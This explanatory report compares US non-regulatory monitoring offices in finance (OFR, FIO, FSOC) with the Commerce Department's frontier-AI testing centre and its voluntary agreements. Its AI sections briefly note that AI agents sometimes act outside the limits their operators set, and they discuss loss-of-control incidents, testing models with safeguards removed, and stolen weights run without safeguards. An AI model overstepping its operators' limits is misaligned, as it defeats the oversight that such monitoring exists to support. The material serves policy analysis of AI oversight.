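# Non-regulatory federal offices for monitoring frontier AI: design and influence

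## What a non-regulatory federal office is and why governments create them

A non-regulatory government office gathers information about an industry and advises officials, but cannot set or enforce rules of conduct for firms in that industry. Two of the best-documented American examples are in the Treasury Department. The Office of Financial Research (OFR) collects financial data and studies risks to the financial system as a whole, and the Federal Insurance Office (FIO) monitors insurance. Congress created both in 2010, after a crisis in which officials found they knew too little about the markets they were trying to rescue. A newer office in the Commerce Department has a similar relationship to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

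### What officials could not see in 2008

In September 2008 the government had to decide quickly whether to save the investment bank Lehman Brothers from bankruptcy, and it let the bank fail. *The National Institute of Finance* (Mendelowitz and Liechty, 2010) traces that choice partly to a belief at the Treasury that Lehman's trading partners had had months to limit their exposure. The day after Lehman failed, the Reserve Fund, a $64.8 billion money market fund, could no longer support its one-dollar share price because of its exposure to Lehman. Investors rushed to withdraw money from the whole $3.5 trillion money market industry. The $2.2 trillion market for commercial paper (short-term loans to companies), which depended on those funds for cash, then froze.

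At the same time, the Treasury Secretary was first learning how bad things were at the insurance group AIG. One of its units had written $441 billion of credit default swaps on mortgage securities. These contracts pay out when a debt defaults, and the unit had neither hedged the risk nor set aside enough to cover the losses. Nobody in government could work out which other firms would fail if AIG did, and the government committed almost $200 billion to rescue it.

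In both cases officials did not know who owed what to whom, especially outside the banks that regulators examined. Tarullo (2010), then a Federal Reserve governor, described this gap in *Equipping financial regulators with the tools necessary to monitor systemic risk*. Firms outside ordinary banking had taken on heavy short-term debt to buy long-term assets. Regulators had too little data to tell how much of this debt there was or which firms held it, and they lacked the authority to collect data from unregulated firms. At the hearing where Tarullo spoke, Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island compared the regulators to pilots "flying blind" in bad weather (Senate Banking Committee, *Equipping Financial Regulators with the Tools Necessary to Monitor Systemic Risk*, 2010).

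Such ignorance can do damage even where the direct losses are small. Mendelowitz and Liechty gave the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. One investment bank could have absorbed the loss of the about $100 million it had at risk in the fund, but it put more than $150 million into a joint rescue because it did not know how much its own trading partners stood to lose.

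Mendelowitz and Liechty, who were campaigning for a new data office, agreed with Tarullo that data were missing but disagreed with him about who should hold them. They called it an open question whether better data would have changed the Lehman decision, but claimed more firmly that officials had no figures with which to compare the two choices. They also complained that in 2009, when the government needed to know whether the big banks had enough capital, it sent the banks economic scenarios and let them calculate the results with the models they had used before the crisis. Tarullo had a higher opinion of that exercise, which he thought showed the value of combining credit experts, economic forecasters and the judgement of bank supervisors.

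### Three bodies from one law

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 was Congress's main response to the crisis. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) rather than the single regulator for risks to the whole financial system that some observers had wanted. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and its voting members include the heads of eight federal regulators. The council cannot impose requirements on firms or markets in general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). When it finds a threat, it recommends that a member agency or Congress act. Its one strong power is designation, which places a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. Congress gave it this power in response to firms like Lehman and AIG, whose distress had deepened the crisis.

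The OFR is the council's source of data and research. One example of its work is the market for repos, short loans against securities: in 2019 the office began to collect data on a part of that market for which none had been available, according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*

Insurance posed a different problem because the states regulate it. The FIO was the first federal body with an express role in that state system (Theodorou, *The Federal Insurance Office*, 2021). It also represents the United States in international insurance negotiations. The idea for the office came from Congressman Paul Kanjorski's Insurance Information Act. By July 2009 the Obama administration had drafted its own version, an "Office of National Insurance", which could recommend directly to the Federal Reserve that it regulate an insurer more strictly (ProgramBusiness, *Administration’s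 Regulatory Plan Calls for Office of National Insurance*, 2009). Under the law Congress passed, the FIO instead makes its recommendation to the FSOC, which decides whether to designate the insurer. The directors of the FIO and the OFR are non-voting members of the council.

### Three marks, and some neighbours

A non-regulatory office is one that collects information about an industry and advises people who hold power over it, but cannot set rules of conduct for the firms it watches. Under the U.S. Code, the FIO has no "general supervisory or regulatory authority over the business of insurance". The OFR may issue rules, but the Code limits them to collecting and standardising data. The OFR can therefore set the format in which a bank reports a loan, but not whether the bank makes the loan.

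A non-regulatory office can therefore still have legal powers. Both Treasury offices can subpoena data from firms, and courts will enforce those subpoenas. The FIO's director also has a narrow statutory power to set aside state measures that breach certain international agreements and treat foreign insurers worse than American ones. The NAIC, the national association of state insurance regulators, nonetheless maintains in *Federal Insurance Office* that the office does not override the state system. The FSOC is the hardest of the three to classify, since designating a firm changes who supervises it. It is still non-regulatory because the Federal Reserve, not the council, writes and enforces the rules for designated firms.

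A regulator may do the same research and also set binding rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the results and publishes them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes. A non-regulatory office could do all of that, but the agency also sets national safety standards that car makers have to meet.

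A self-regulatory organisation has authority over firms but is not part of the government. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokers and punishes those who break them. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

Outside advisory committees can do less than a non-regulatory office because they depend on the body they advise for both information and action. In August 2013, the OFR's own advisory committee urged the office to do "whatever it takes" to obtain the data behind bank regulators' stress tests (Carrier Management, 2013). By that December, the OFR had still not made a formal request to the Federal Reserve.

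Governments also create temporary task forces. In October 2026 President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to study the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Its charter runs for 120 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, though the government may extend the work or hand it to another body. Four months is long enough to produce recommendations but too short to build the series of comparable annual figures that officials lacked in 2008.

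### Why leave out the power to regulate?

The people who proposed the Office of Financial Research (OFR) wanted it to watch for danger but have no power to act on it. Mendelowitz and Liechty argued that an office with no regulatory powers would never have to report on the results of its own regulation, and so could be more objective about the results of other agencies' regulation. Another motive, according to Washington Monthly's *The Most Important Agency You've Never Heard Of* (2016), was that an office that wrote only data standards would escape at least some of the lobbying and political pressure that regulators face.

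Tarullo made the best case against this separation in his testimony. He argued that supervisors examine firms continually, so they know which figures help them spot trouble and which are merely expensive to collect. He said data collection should follow the needs of those who use the data, and asked the senators for "considerable symmetry between regulatory responsibility and data collection". The Federal Reserve had an interest in this conclusion, as the campaigners did in theirs. The two arguments are compatible, because separation from the regulators leaves an office freer to criticise them but less able to judge what data to ask for.

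Politics probably mattered too. A non-regulatory office takes almost no power from existing authorities, which makes it easier for them to accept. The FIO's statute, for example, has separate clauses that preserve the authority of the states, the federal financial regulators and the US Trade Representative.

### How the OFR came about

The OFR began as a private campaign. Participants at a February 2009 conference on statistics in bank regulation concluded that regulators had lacked the data to anticipate the financial crisis. In June, one of them presented a plan for a new body at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Carrier Management called the proposed body a National Weather Service for financial storms. The group, which named itself the Committee to Establish the National Institute of Finance, also spoke to officials, including Neal Wolin of the Treasury. Its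 members came from universities, regulatory agencies and finance, and they paid their own expenses.

The proposed institute would have two parts. A data centre would collect records of transactions and holdings from banks, brokers, hedge funds, insurers and other financial firms. These records would use a standard identifier for each firm and product, so that an analyst could see who was on the other side of a contract. A research centre would use the records to measure risk across the system and investigate disruptions after they happened.

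Senator Reed took up the plan. He wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking it to examine what data and tools regulators had and what they still needed, and the National Research Council's *Technical Capabilities Necessary for Regulation of Systemic Financial Risk* (2010) reprints the letter. On 4 February 2010 he introduced a bill that included both centres and a director whom the President would appoint and the Senate would confirm, according to LegiScan's page for the *National Institute of Finance Act of 2010* (2010). At the hearing eight days later, Tarullo said the alternatives were a free-standing agency, more authority for an existing one, or something in between.

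The Dodd-Frank Act kept the bill's main features but not the free-standing institute. Critics on several sides disliked the idea of adding a financial agency when many wanted fewer. The Treasury also seems to have resisted. Allen's *Resurrecting the OFR*, relying on a 2018 newspaper report, says that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner reportedly opposed the plan and that his officials apparently persuaded lawmakers not to create a stand-alone body. Congress instead placed the OFR inside the Treasury, whose Secretary also chairs the council that the office serves. Allen judges that the OFR never had the political independence its founders hoped for, but finds it hard to say how much this hurt its work.

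### The Commerce Department's AI testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in Britain, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave more weight to AI's commercial potential, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. After a September 2026 order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the centre was renamed again. By mid-October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "CAISI" is still the most convenient name for all three periods. The centre is part of the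 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of what their models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its work includes pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's capabilities and safeguards before public release. Neither the developers nor the rest of the government is legally required to act on its findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* stresses.

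The three financial bodies owe their existence to an act of Congress, while CAISI began as a decision of the executive branch.

| Body | Created | Legal basis | Parent department | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFR | 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act, Title I | Treasury | Collects and standardises financial data; studies risks to the whole system for the FSOC |
| FIO | 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act, Title V | Treasury | Monitors insurance; advises the Treasury Secretary; represents the US in international insurance talks |
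| FSOC | 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act, Title I | Treasury, whose Secretary chairs it | Identifies threats to financial stability; recommends action; designates firms for Federal Reserve supervision |
| CAISI | 2023 | Executive decision; no founding statute of its own | Commerce, within NIST | Tests AI models under voluntary agreements; helps to develop guidelines and voluntary standards |

### The question

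An office that cannot issue orders changes what happens only when someone else acts on its findings, whether a regulator, a cabinet secretary, Congress or the firm itself. Mendelowitz told Washington Monthly that the institute he wanted would be like a biblical prophet, "speaking truth to power", but those in power may not listen. Success is also hard to observe, because an effective warning prevents the crisis it predicted. Richard Berner, the OFR's first director, acknowledged in the same article that it would become clear only with time, as the financial system met new shocks, whether the office had succeeded. A more practical test is whether, in particular decisions, a regulator, a lawmaker or a company did something that it would not have done without the office.

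## Powers to collect information without powers to regulate

Rulemaking is the procedure by which a US agency issues legally binding rules, normally after publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The OFR and the FIO mostly lack this power, though the OFR can write binding rules about data. Both offices can also issue subpoenas, and the FIO has power over state measures, but the law attaches detailed conditions to these powers.

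### Rules and reports at the OFR

Section 153 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives the Office of Financial Research (OFR) seven duties and lets it issue rules for three of them: collecting data for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, standardising the types and formats of that data, and helping the regulators on the council decide what data to collect and in what form. The OFR must consult the Treasury Secretary when making these rules. It has no rulemaking power for its research or risk-measurement duties. The Congressional Research Service therefore does not count the OFR as a regulator, even though some of its rules bind private firms.

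The regulators on the council must apply the OFR's data standards to the firms they supervise. If one of them has not done so within three years of the final rule, the OFR may apply the standard to those firms itself. This unusual power lets a research office, in principle, bypass the Federal Reserve or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). However, the same paragraph of the statute preserves each regulator's authority to collect data in whatever format it requires, so a regulator could keep its old forms and leave firms to report twice.

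The OFR's best-known standard, the legal entity identifier, came out of an international initiative. It is a code that identifies each party to a financial transaction. Allen cites OFR figures showing that institutions in 186 countries had obtained more than 300,000 of these codes by late 2014. Berner, the OFR's first director, told a hearing in December 2017 that the codes would have made exposures to Lehman Brothers easier to identify and manage (House Committee on Financial Services, *Examining the Office of Financial Research*, 2018).

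Section 154 of the Act lets the OFR require periodic or one-off reports from any financial company to assess whether the company, or a market in which it trades, threatens financial stability. The FSOC decides whether to require them, or the OFR's director does in consultation with the FSOC. "Any financial company" includes hedge funds and other firms outside ordinary banking, where Tarullo had found the worst gaps in 2010. When a regulator already supervises the company, the U.S. Code requires the OFR to coordinate with that regulator and, "whenever possible", use information the regulator can supply.

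If a firm does not cooperate, the director can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or data. The director must first find in writing that the office needs the data for its work and that it has coordinated with the firm's main regulator. The law does not require the regulator's consent, so the regulator cannot veto a subpoena, though it can apparently delay one. The OFR cannot fine a firm that ignores a subpoena. It has to ask a federal district court to order the firm to comply, and the court can punish the firm for contempt if it still refuses.

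### The FIO's longer route to the same data

The FIO may require an insurer, or a company affiliated with one, to submit whatever data the office reasonably needs. Its authority does not cover health insurance, crop insurance or most long-term care insurance. The office may exempt insurers below a minimum size that it sets, but the NAIC's *Federal Insurance Office (FIO)* describes that threshold as still undefined.

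Before the FIO collects anything from an insurer, it has to work through a sequence that the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* lays down:

1. The office asks every relevant federal agency and state insurance regulator whether they have the information, and checks public sources.
2. If the information is available from any of them in good time, the office must get it there.
3. If it is not, the office must comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which federal agencies publish a proposed collection for comment and obtain clearance from the White House budget office.
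4. Only then may the office collect the data from the insurer. A subpoena requires a further written finding that the FIO needs the data for its functions and has completed the coordination with other agencies.

Congress also told the OFR to rely on other agencies' data where possible, but the FIO's duty is stricter. It must get the data from another source whenever that source can provide them in time. The law authorises states to give the FIO their data but does not oblige them to. A state that says it has the figures and then delivers them slowly can delay the process until the director decides that the data are not available "in a timely manner".

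The power to preempt, or override, state measures is even narrower. It covers only measures that breach a "covered agreement" and disadvantage insurers from the partner country. The United States makes these agreements with foreign governments on rules that keep insurers solvent. Before preempting a measure, the director must consult the state and the US Trade Representative, publish a notice and consider comments. The director must then notify the state and four committees of Congress of the decision and wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. If someone challenges the decision in court, the judge considers the matter afresh and does not have to defer to the director's view.

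The FIO cannot use this power against state measures on premiums, underwriting (how insurers choose and price risks), sales practices or required coverage. It can use it against a state's capital and solvency rules only where they disadvantage foreign insurers. An agreement displaces a state measure only after the director has made a separate finding about that measure. The Pinpoint Policy Institute, an advocacy group hostile to the office, therefore overstates how directly the statute works when it claims that in 2017 the FIO committed American insurers to European-style capital requirements, "directly preempting state-level regulators".

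### Subpoenas that nobody has sent

Neither office seems to have ever used its subpoena power. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at a confirmation hearing in April 2023 that the OFR had "apparently" never used it in the 13 years since Congress created the office, according to her office's *At Hearing, Senator Warren Secures Commitment from OFR Nominee* (2023). There is no public record of an FIO subpoena. The FIO's one serious attempt to collect data directly from insurers ended in an agreement with state regulators.

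Warren considered the OFR's restraint a failure. For years, she said, the office had identified gaps in the data on climate risk, private funds, cryptocurrencies and cybersecurity without filling them. The OFR had written that regulators needed more data on trading in crypto-linked contracts, because trouble could spread through closely connected exchanges. In January 2022, Warren and Senator Reed had already asked the office which data it meant and how it would use its legal powers to get them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022). They wrote again on the day of the 2023 hearing, five weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and reminded the office that Congress had given it subpoena power so that it could serve as an early warning system (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023).

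At the hearing, Warren asked Ron Borzekowski, President Biden's nominee for director, to commit to using subpoenas. He first promised to gather data in whatever way was necessary, and when she pressed him, he agreed to use "all tools available". He also said data should be collected early because officials in 2008 and 2009 had to scramble for it once things had begun to go wrong.

An unused subpoena power is weaker evidence of timidity than Warren suggested. A subpoena suits a single question to a reluctant firm, but an office monitoring a market needs the same figures from many firms every day, in the same format, and a rule is better for collecting them. The OFR has used its rulemaking power to collect such data on the repo market. Warren's complaint is stronger for cryptocurrencies and private funds, where by her account the office kept reporting the same gaps.

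### How the OFR mapped the repo market

In a repurchase agreement, or repo, one party sells a security for cash and agrees to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The seller is in effect borrowing cash, with the security as collateral and the difference between the two prices as interest. Hedge funds use repos to pay for large holdings of Treasury securities, and money market funds lend through them to earn interest on cash they may need back at short notice.

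Lenders usually protect themselves with a haircut, which is the gap between the value of the collateral and the loan, as a percentage of the collateral's value. With a 2% haircut, $100 of Treasuries backs a $98 loan. If the borrower defaults after the securities have lost 3% of their value, the lender sells them for $97 and loses $1. With a zero haircut, the same securities back a $100 loan, and the lender loses $3.

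The haircut also limits how much a borrower can buy. At 2%, a fund has to put in $2 for every $100 of Treasuries, so $10 million of its own money can support a $500 million position. At zero, the haircut sets no limit. If prices then fall, funds with little money of their own may have to sell quickly, which pushes prices down further. A regulator therefore needs to know what haircuts lenders are charging to judge how fragile the Treasury market is.

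For a long time regulators could see only parts of the repo market. Some repos go through a central clearing house, which stands between the two parties, takes on the risk that either defaults, and has a record of every trade it clears. In other repos a large bank looks after the collateral for both sides, and its books provide a similar record. But in an uncleared bilateral repo the borrower and the lender deal directly with each other, and only they know the terms. Bank examiners could look at one bank's trades, but nobody could add up the whole segment. Brookings cites Federal Reserve estimates that the US repo market has a gross size of $12 trillion, including $4.6 trillion in uncleared bilateral trades.

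The OFR began with a voluntary pilot, run with the Federal Reserve in early 2015, in which a small group of large dealers supplied snapshots of their bilateral trades. A few snapshots could show how the trades worked, but not how the market changed from week to week.

The first rule came in February 2019 and covered centrally cleared repos, with collection beginning that October. This part of the market was easier to cover because a clearing house could report for everyone who traded through it. The work was also easier to justify because banks and regulators were looking for a replacement for LIBOR, a discredited interest rate benchmark on which trillions of dollars of mortgages and other products depended. Berner had told the 2017 hearing that the repo data would help to produce an alternative. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York now uses data from the OFR and other sources to calculate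 LIBOR's successor, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate. In September 2020 the OFR also began publishing repo data for anyone to use.

Data on uncleared bilateral repo trades were harder to collect because no clearing house could report them, and the Office of Financial Research (OFR) ran another pilot before writing a rule. The OFR describes this market as "largely opaque" and lists the pilot among its main projects for fiscal year 2022. Nine dealers supplied data on their trades for three days in June 2022. The OFR found that about 74% of the Treasury repo in the sample, by volume, had a zero haircut.

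That share should be read with care because it came from nine firms on three days, and because a zero haircut on one trade does not always mean that the lender has no protection. A hedge fund may borrow cash against one Treasury security while it lends cash to the same dealer against another. The two trades partly offset each other, so the dealer may ask for a margin payment on the combined position instead of taking a haircut on either trade. Trade-by-trade figures cannot show how often dealers do this or whether they ask for enough margin. Still, the pilot gave regulators a figure to debate, where before there had been only a suspicion of loose lending.

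In May 2024 the OFR issued a rule that made the collection permanent. It applies to firms with at least $10 billion of such borrowing on an average day. The first dealers started daily reports in December 2024, almost ten years after the first pilot and more than fourteen years after Congress created the office. The slow pace had benefits, since the pilots showed the OFR which details dealers could report and at what cost. But an office that takes a decade to fill one known gap in its data will be of limited use against a risk that grows faster.

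### The FIO's attempt to collect climate data from insurers

The FIO had less success with a more contentious subject, climate risk. In May 2021 President Biden issued an executive order that, according to Rough Notes' *Shell Game*, envisaged a final report on climate risk and insurance within 120 days. In October 2022 the FIO proposed to collect climate-related data by ZIP code from hundreds of property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars and businesses. It wanted to see whether people in places exposed to storms, floods and fires were losing affordable cover.

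In March 2023 House Republicans asked what coordination with state regulators had taken place before the Federal Insurance Office (FIO) sought data, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Congressman Flood & House Republicans Voice Concern Over Federal Agency's Data Harvesting* (2023). The FIO had no legal right to demand the data without that coordination.

That September, Representative Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin introduced the Insurance Data Protection Act to take away the FIO's subpoena power. NAMIC, the trade association for mutual insurers, welcomed the bill. It argued that Congress had meant subpoenas to be a last resort and that the FIO seemed to be treating them as a first resort. The FIO was still going ahead in November, when NAMIC called the data collection "unprecedented and duplicative" and noted that state regulators had gathered climate-related data for more than a decade.

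In 2024 the FIO gave way and agreed with the NAIC, the association of state regulators, that the states would collect the data from insurers and share them. The Pinpoint Policy Institute presented this as a retreat under pressure from the industry and the states, which seems accurate but incomplete. Rough Notes, a magazine for insurance agents, blamed lobbyists, pressure groups and possibly a majority of state regulators for three years of delay. But the states started a joint national collection only after the FIO had threatened to bypass them, so the threat may have achieved something even though the FIO never carried it out.

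Some states were still reluctant to take part. A group of federal legislators urged the FIO to subpoena any state that did not submit its data, and urged the NAIC to name the states that refused. The subpoena request was legally flawed because the FIO can subpoena only data that it may require from insurers and their affiliates, and a state insurance department is neither. If a state withheld its data, the FIO's lawful remedy was to request the data from insurers in that state, which it had just agreed to avoid.

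The Treasury published the resulting study in January 2025. It drew on about 246 million homeowners policies from more than 330 insurers between 2018 and 2022. Average premiums rose 8.7% faster than inflation over the period. In the fifth of ZIP codes with the highest expected losses from climate-related perils, households paid $2,321 a year on average, 82% more than households in the fifth with the lowest. Insurers in the riskiest areas were also about 80% more likely to decline to renew a policy.

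Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the FIO called these the "most comprehensive data on homeowners insurance in history", while industry associations called the report misleading, incomplete and flawed. Both descriptions could be right. Nobody had compiled such detailed national figures before. But comparing risky and safe ZIP codes does not show how much of the difference comes from a changing climate, because homes on hurricane coasts have always cost more to insure. The newest figures were also two years old on publication, and prices had kept changing since. The FIO took more than three and a half years to answer a question that the White House had wanted answered in four months.

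### Privacy, duplication and the "Big Brother" charge

The OFR met hostility almost as soon as it was created. Jeb Hensarling, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called it "Big Brother". The committee released a video titled "The Office of Financial Research is Watching You", which told viewers that the office could see their personal transactions. Allen describes the video as terrifying and its central claim as misleading. In its repo collections, at least, the OFR has gathered data on trades between financial institutions, not on consumers' purchases.

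The fear had some basis in the law's wording. Section 154 directs the OFR to collect "financial transaction data" from financial companies and contains no express exception for the accounts of ordinary customers, relying instead on other safeguards. The office's data centre may not include confidential data in its public databases, and the director must keep the data secure. Agencies that receive data from the OFR must protect them at least as well as the OFR does, and may pass them to others only with the FSOC's permission. Insurers that give data to the FIO keep any legal privilege over them, and earlier confidentiality agreements still apply. These rules protect against misuse by officials more fully than against theft. At a hearing on the OFR's second annual report, Representatives Sean Duffy and Mike Fitzpatrick questioned whether the office could protect the data it received, according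 to Federal Financial Analytics' *OFR Catches More Flack over Asset Management, Data Security*. A store of every large dealer's positions would be valuable to a thief or a rival trader, and no statute can remove the risk that someone would steal it.

Another objection is that the offices duplicate the work of others. At the 2017 hearing, Representative Ann Wagner, who chaired the subcommittee, said her committee had found as many as 20 other federal bodies that would remain if Congress abolished the OFR. She named the Treasury's Office of Economic Policy and the Federal Reserve's financial stability division, which also watches markets for threats. Al Green, the senior Democrat, replied that the OFR was the "sentinel" that looked for the next AIG or Lehman, and that Congress should repair the troubled office rather than close it.

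Wagner's argument is stronger against the OFR's research than against its data collection. Several agencies study financial stability, and it is hard to show what one more adds. But no other body was collecting data on the bilateral repo trades, and the law already requires the OFR to use existing sources where it can. In June 2025 dozens of former officials, academics and business leaders made a similar case in a letter to Congress, and added that the OFR's data collections had broad support in the financial industry. Berner, a founder of the OFR, signed the letter, so it was partly a defence of his own work.

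Duplication is a more serious charge in insurance because the states have regulated the industry for well over a century. The NAIC accepts that the Treasury should have insurance experts on its staff, but it objects to the office's subpoena and data powers, which it says exceed the Treasury's role, duplicate the states' work and undermine their independence. In December 2024 insurance commissioners from nine states asked the incoming Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency to eliminate the office (Hilton 2024, *State regulators want to put the kibosh on the Federal Insurance Office*). State regulators have an interest in keeping a federal rival small, but they can fairly point out that the homeowners study went ahead without a federal subpoena.

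Some critics suspect that the stated reasons for collecting data hide other purposes. Fitzgerald said that the FIO had sought underwriting data "under the guise of climate risk" to advance a political agenda. The Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Leads Legislation to Prevent Federal Overreach* makes much the same accusation and presents her Senate version of the bill as a way to cut duplicate requests and protect consumers' information. Senator Reed has tried to allay this kind of suspicion about the OFR. In American Banker's *Senior Democrat calls for reinvigoration of post-Dodd Frank research office*, he said that subpoenas were for closing gaps in public and commercial data, not for "fishing expeditions". He had in mind the lightly regulated lenders that take on banks' risks through complicated contracts.

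A House committee approved Fitzgerald's bill by 28 votes to 22 in April 2024, according to ProPublica's *Insurance Data Protection Act*, but it did not become law, and he introduced it again in May 2025. The new text, in the U.S. Congress' *Insurance Data Protection Act*, would repeal the FIO's subpoena power and stop the FIO and financial regulators from collecting data directly from insurers. When the first version appeared, ThinkAdvisor's *Bill Could Limit Treasury Unit's Ability to Probe Insurers* (2023) explained that insurers would spend less on answering requests, and customers might pay slightly less as a result, but federal officials would find it harder to get quick answers about trouble in the industry, which is a real concern after AIG.

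### Data that other agencies keep to themselves

Both offices depend on other agencies for much of their information, and neither can force an agency to provide it. The OFR's subpoena power covers only financial companies. Allen, relying on a 2018 newspaper report, writes that other financial regulators reportedly refused to give the OFR data and that this made the office less effective. The OFR also waited a long time for the Federal Reserve's stress test data, which its own advisers had urged it to obtain in 2013, although in that case it had been slow to ask.

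Regulators have some good reasons to withhold data from the OFR. They often collect it under promises of confidentiality, and they would be blamed if another agency leaked it. A less admirable reason may be that the OFR could use the data to check their work. If a regulator refuses, the OFR could treat the data as unavailable and demand it from the firms, but the firms would then have to report the same figures twice and would justifiably complain.

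The OFR has tried to solve this through cooperation. It leads a data committee that includes the chief data officers of the FSOC's member agencies, and the committee updates an inventory of the agencies' data each year. The inventory lets analysts at one agency find out what data another holds, which is useful in a system with so many regulators, but the agency that holds the data can still refuse to share it.

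The OFR has faced the same complaint from its own overseers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the 2017 hearing that meetings with OFR officials had often taken months to arrange and that it had faced delays in getting documents. Berner replied that the OFR had supplied every witness and document the auditors wanted, and that both sides had caused the delays.

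## What the government can learn about frontier AI developers

The OFR can order a hedge fund to report its trades, and can go to court if the fund refuses. CAISI has no such power over an AI developer. It learns about frontier models mainly from companies that have agreed to let it test them. A June 2026 executive order gave security agencies a larger role in this testing but left it voluntary.

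### What a monitor would need to see

The training run is the earliest warning of a more capable model. Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. A very large run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so a monitoring office that knew about it would have some time to prepare. But compute alone is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of calculations.

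A monitor would need to test what a model can do, preferably before release, while the developer can still strengthen the model's safeguards and software owners can fix vulnerabilities it might exploit. But some risks arise before release. A company may use a new model internally for months, with access to its own code and computers. Thieves may copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and run it without the developer's safeguards. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, sometimes act outside the limits their operators set. So a monitor would want to know which models a company uses only internally, and to be told promptly about security breaches and loss-of-control incidents.

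A monitoring office would also want to know how much AI research is done by AI systems. If models do more of the work of designing and training their successors, each generation could arrive sooner, and an office that relied on annual reports would fall behind. Companies could report, for example, the share of research tasks that models complete without human help. They would first have to agree on what counts as a task. The Office of Financial Research's data standards address this kind of problem in finance.

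The table shows how much of this information reached federal offices in late 2026. Besides CAISI, it includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian computer networks.

| Information | Does a federal office get it? | From whom | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No regular reports since January 2025 | – | None |
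| Capabilities before release | Yes, in part: CAISI tests models, and the NSA assesses their cyber capabilities | Developers that take part | Voluntary |
| Models used only inside the company | Occasionally, when a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model | Developers with CAISI agreements | Voluntary |
| Security breaches and loss-of-control incidents | In part: CAISI and the NSA invite reports, and CISA receives some cyber incident reports | Developers | Voluntary, except where cybersecurity law requires a report to CISA |
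| Automation of AI research | No known regular reports | – | None |

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agreements gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

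The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them to match its priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

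The agreements allow tests both before and after release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses a tester's request to break into a computer, the tester learns something about the safeguards but little about the model's hacking skill. A criminal who got around the safeguards or stole the weights could use that skill. With the safeguards removed, CAISI can measure the skill directly, and it can then test how well the safeguards in the public version prevent its use.

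The agreements also permit testing in classified settings. This matters most for weapons and cyberattacks, where the government may not be able to show a company the information needed to judge a model's answers. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government, to advise on national security risks. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI can therefore draw on weapons or intelligence experts whom a small measurement office would struggle to hire.

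A company can refuse most of this. It can decline to sign an agreement, and CAISI, which has no subpoena power, has no evident means of forcing a company that has signed to hand over a particular model. NIST's word "frequently" also implies that developers sometimes keep the safeguards on. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since they get expert testing and may hear about a flaw before their customers do. But those reasons are weakest when a company expects a test to delay a profitable release or reveal something embarrassing.

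Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. The department gave no immediate explanation. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* later reported, from unnamed sources, that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order. The same officials had CAISI stop publishing its assessments. CAISI continued to test models internally, so the agreements seem to have remained in effect.

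### The compulsory reports that ended in 2025

For a short time, AI developers had to report to the federal government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 14110, to require reports from them under the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the President direct industry for national defence and includes a power to demand information from companies.

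Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would take about a month to reach the higher threshold. Developers above it had to tell the government about:

- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them
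- who held the model's weights, and how the holders kept them secure
- the results of their own tests for dangerous capabilities.

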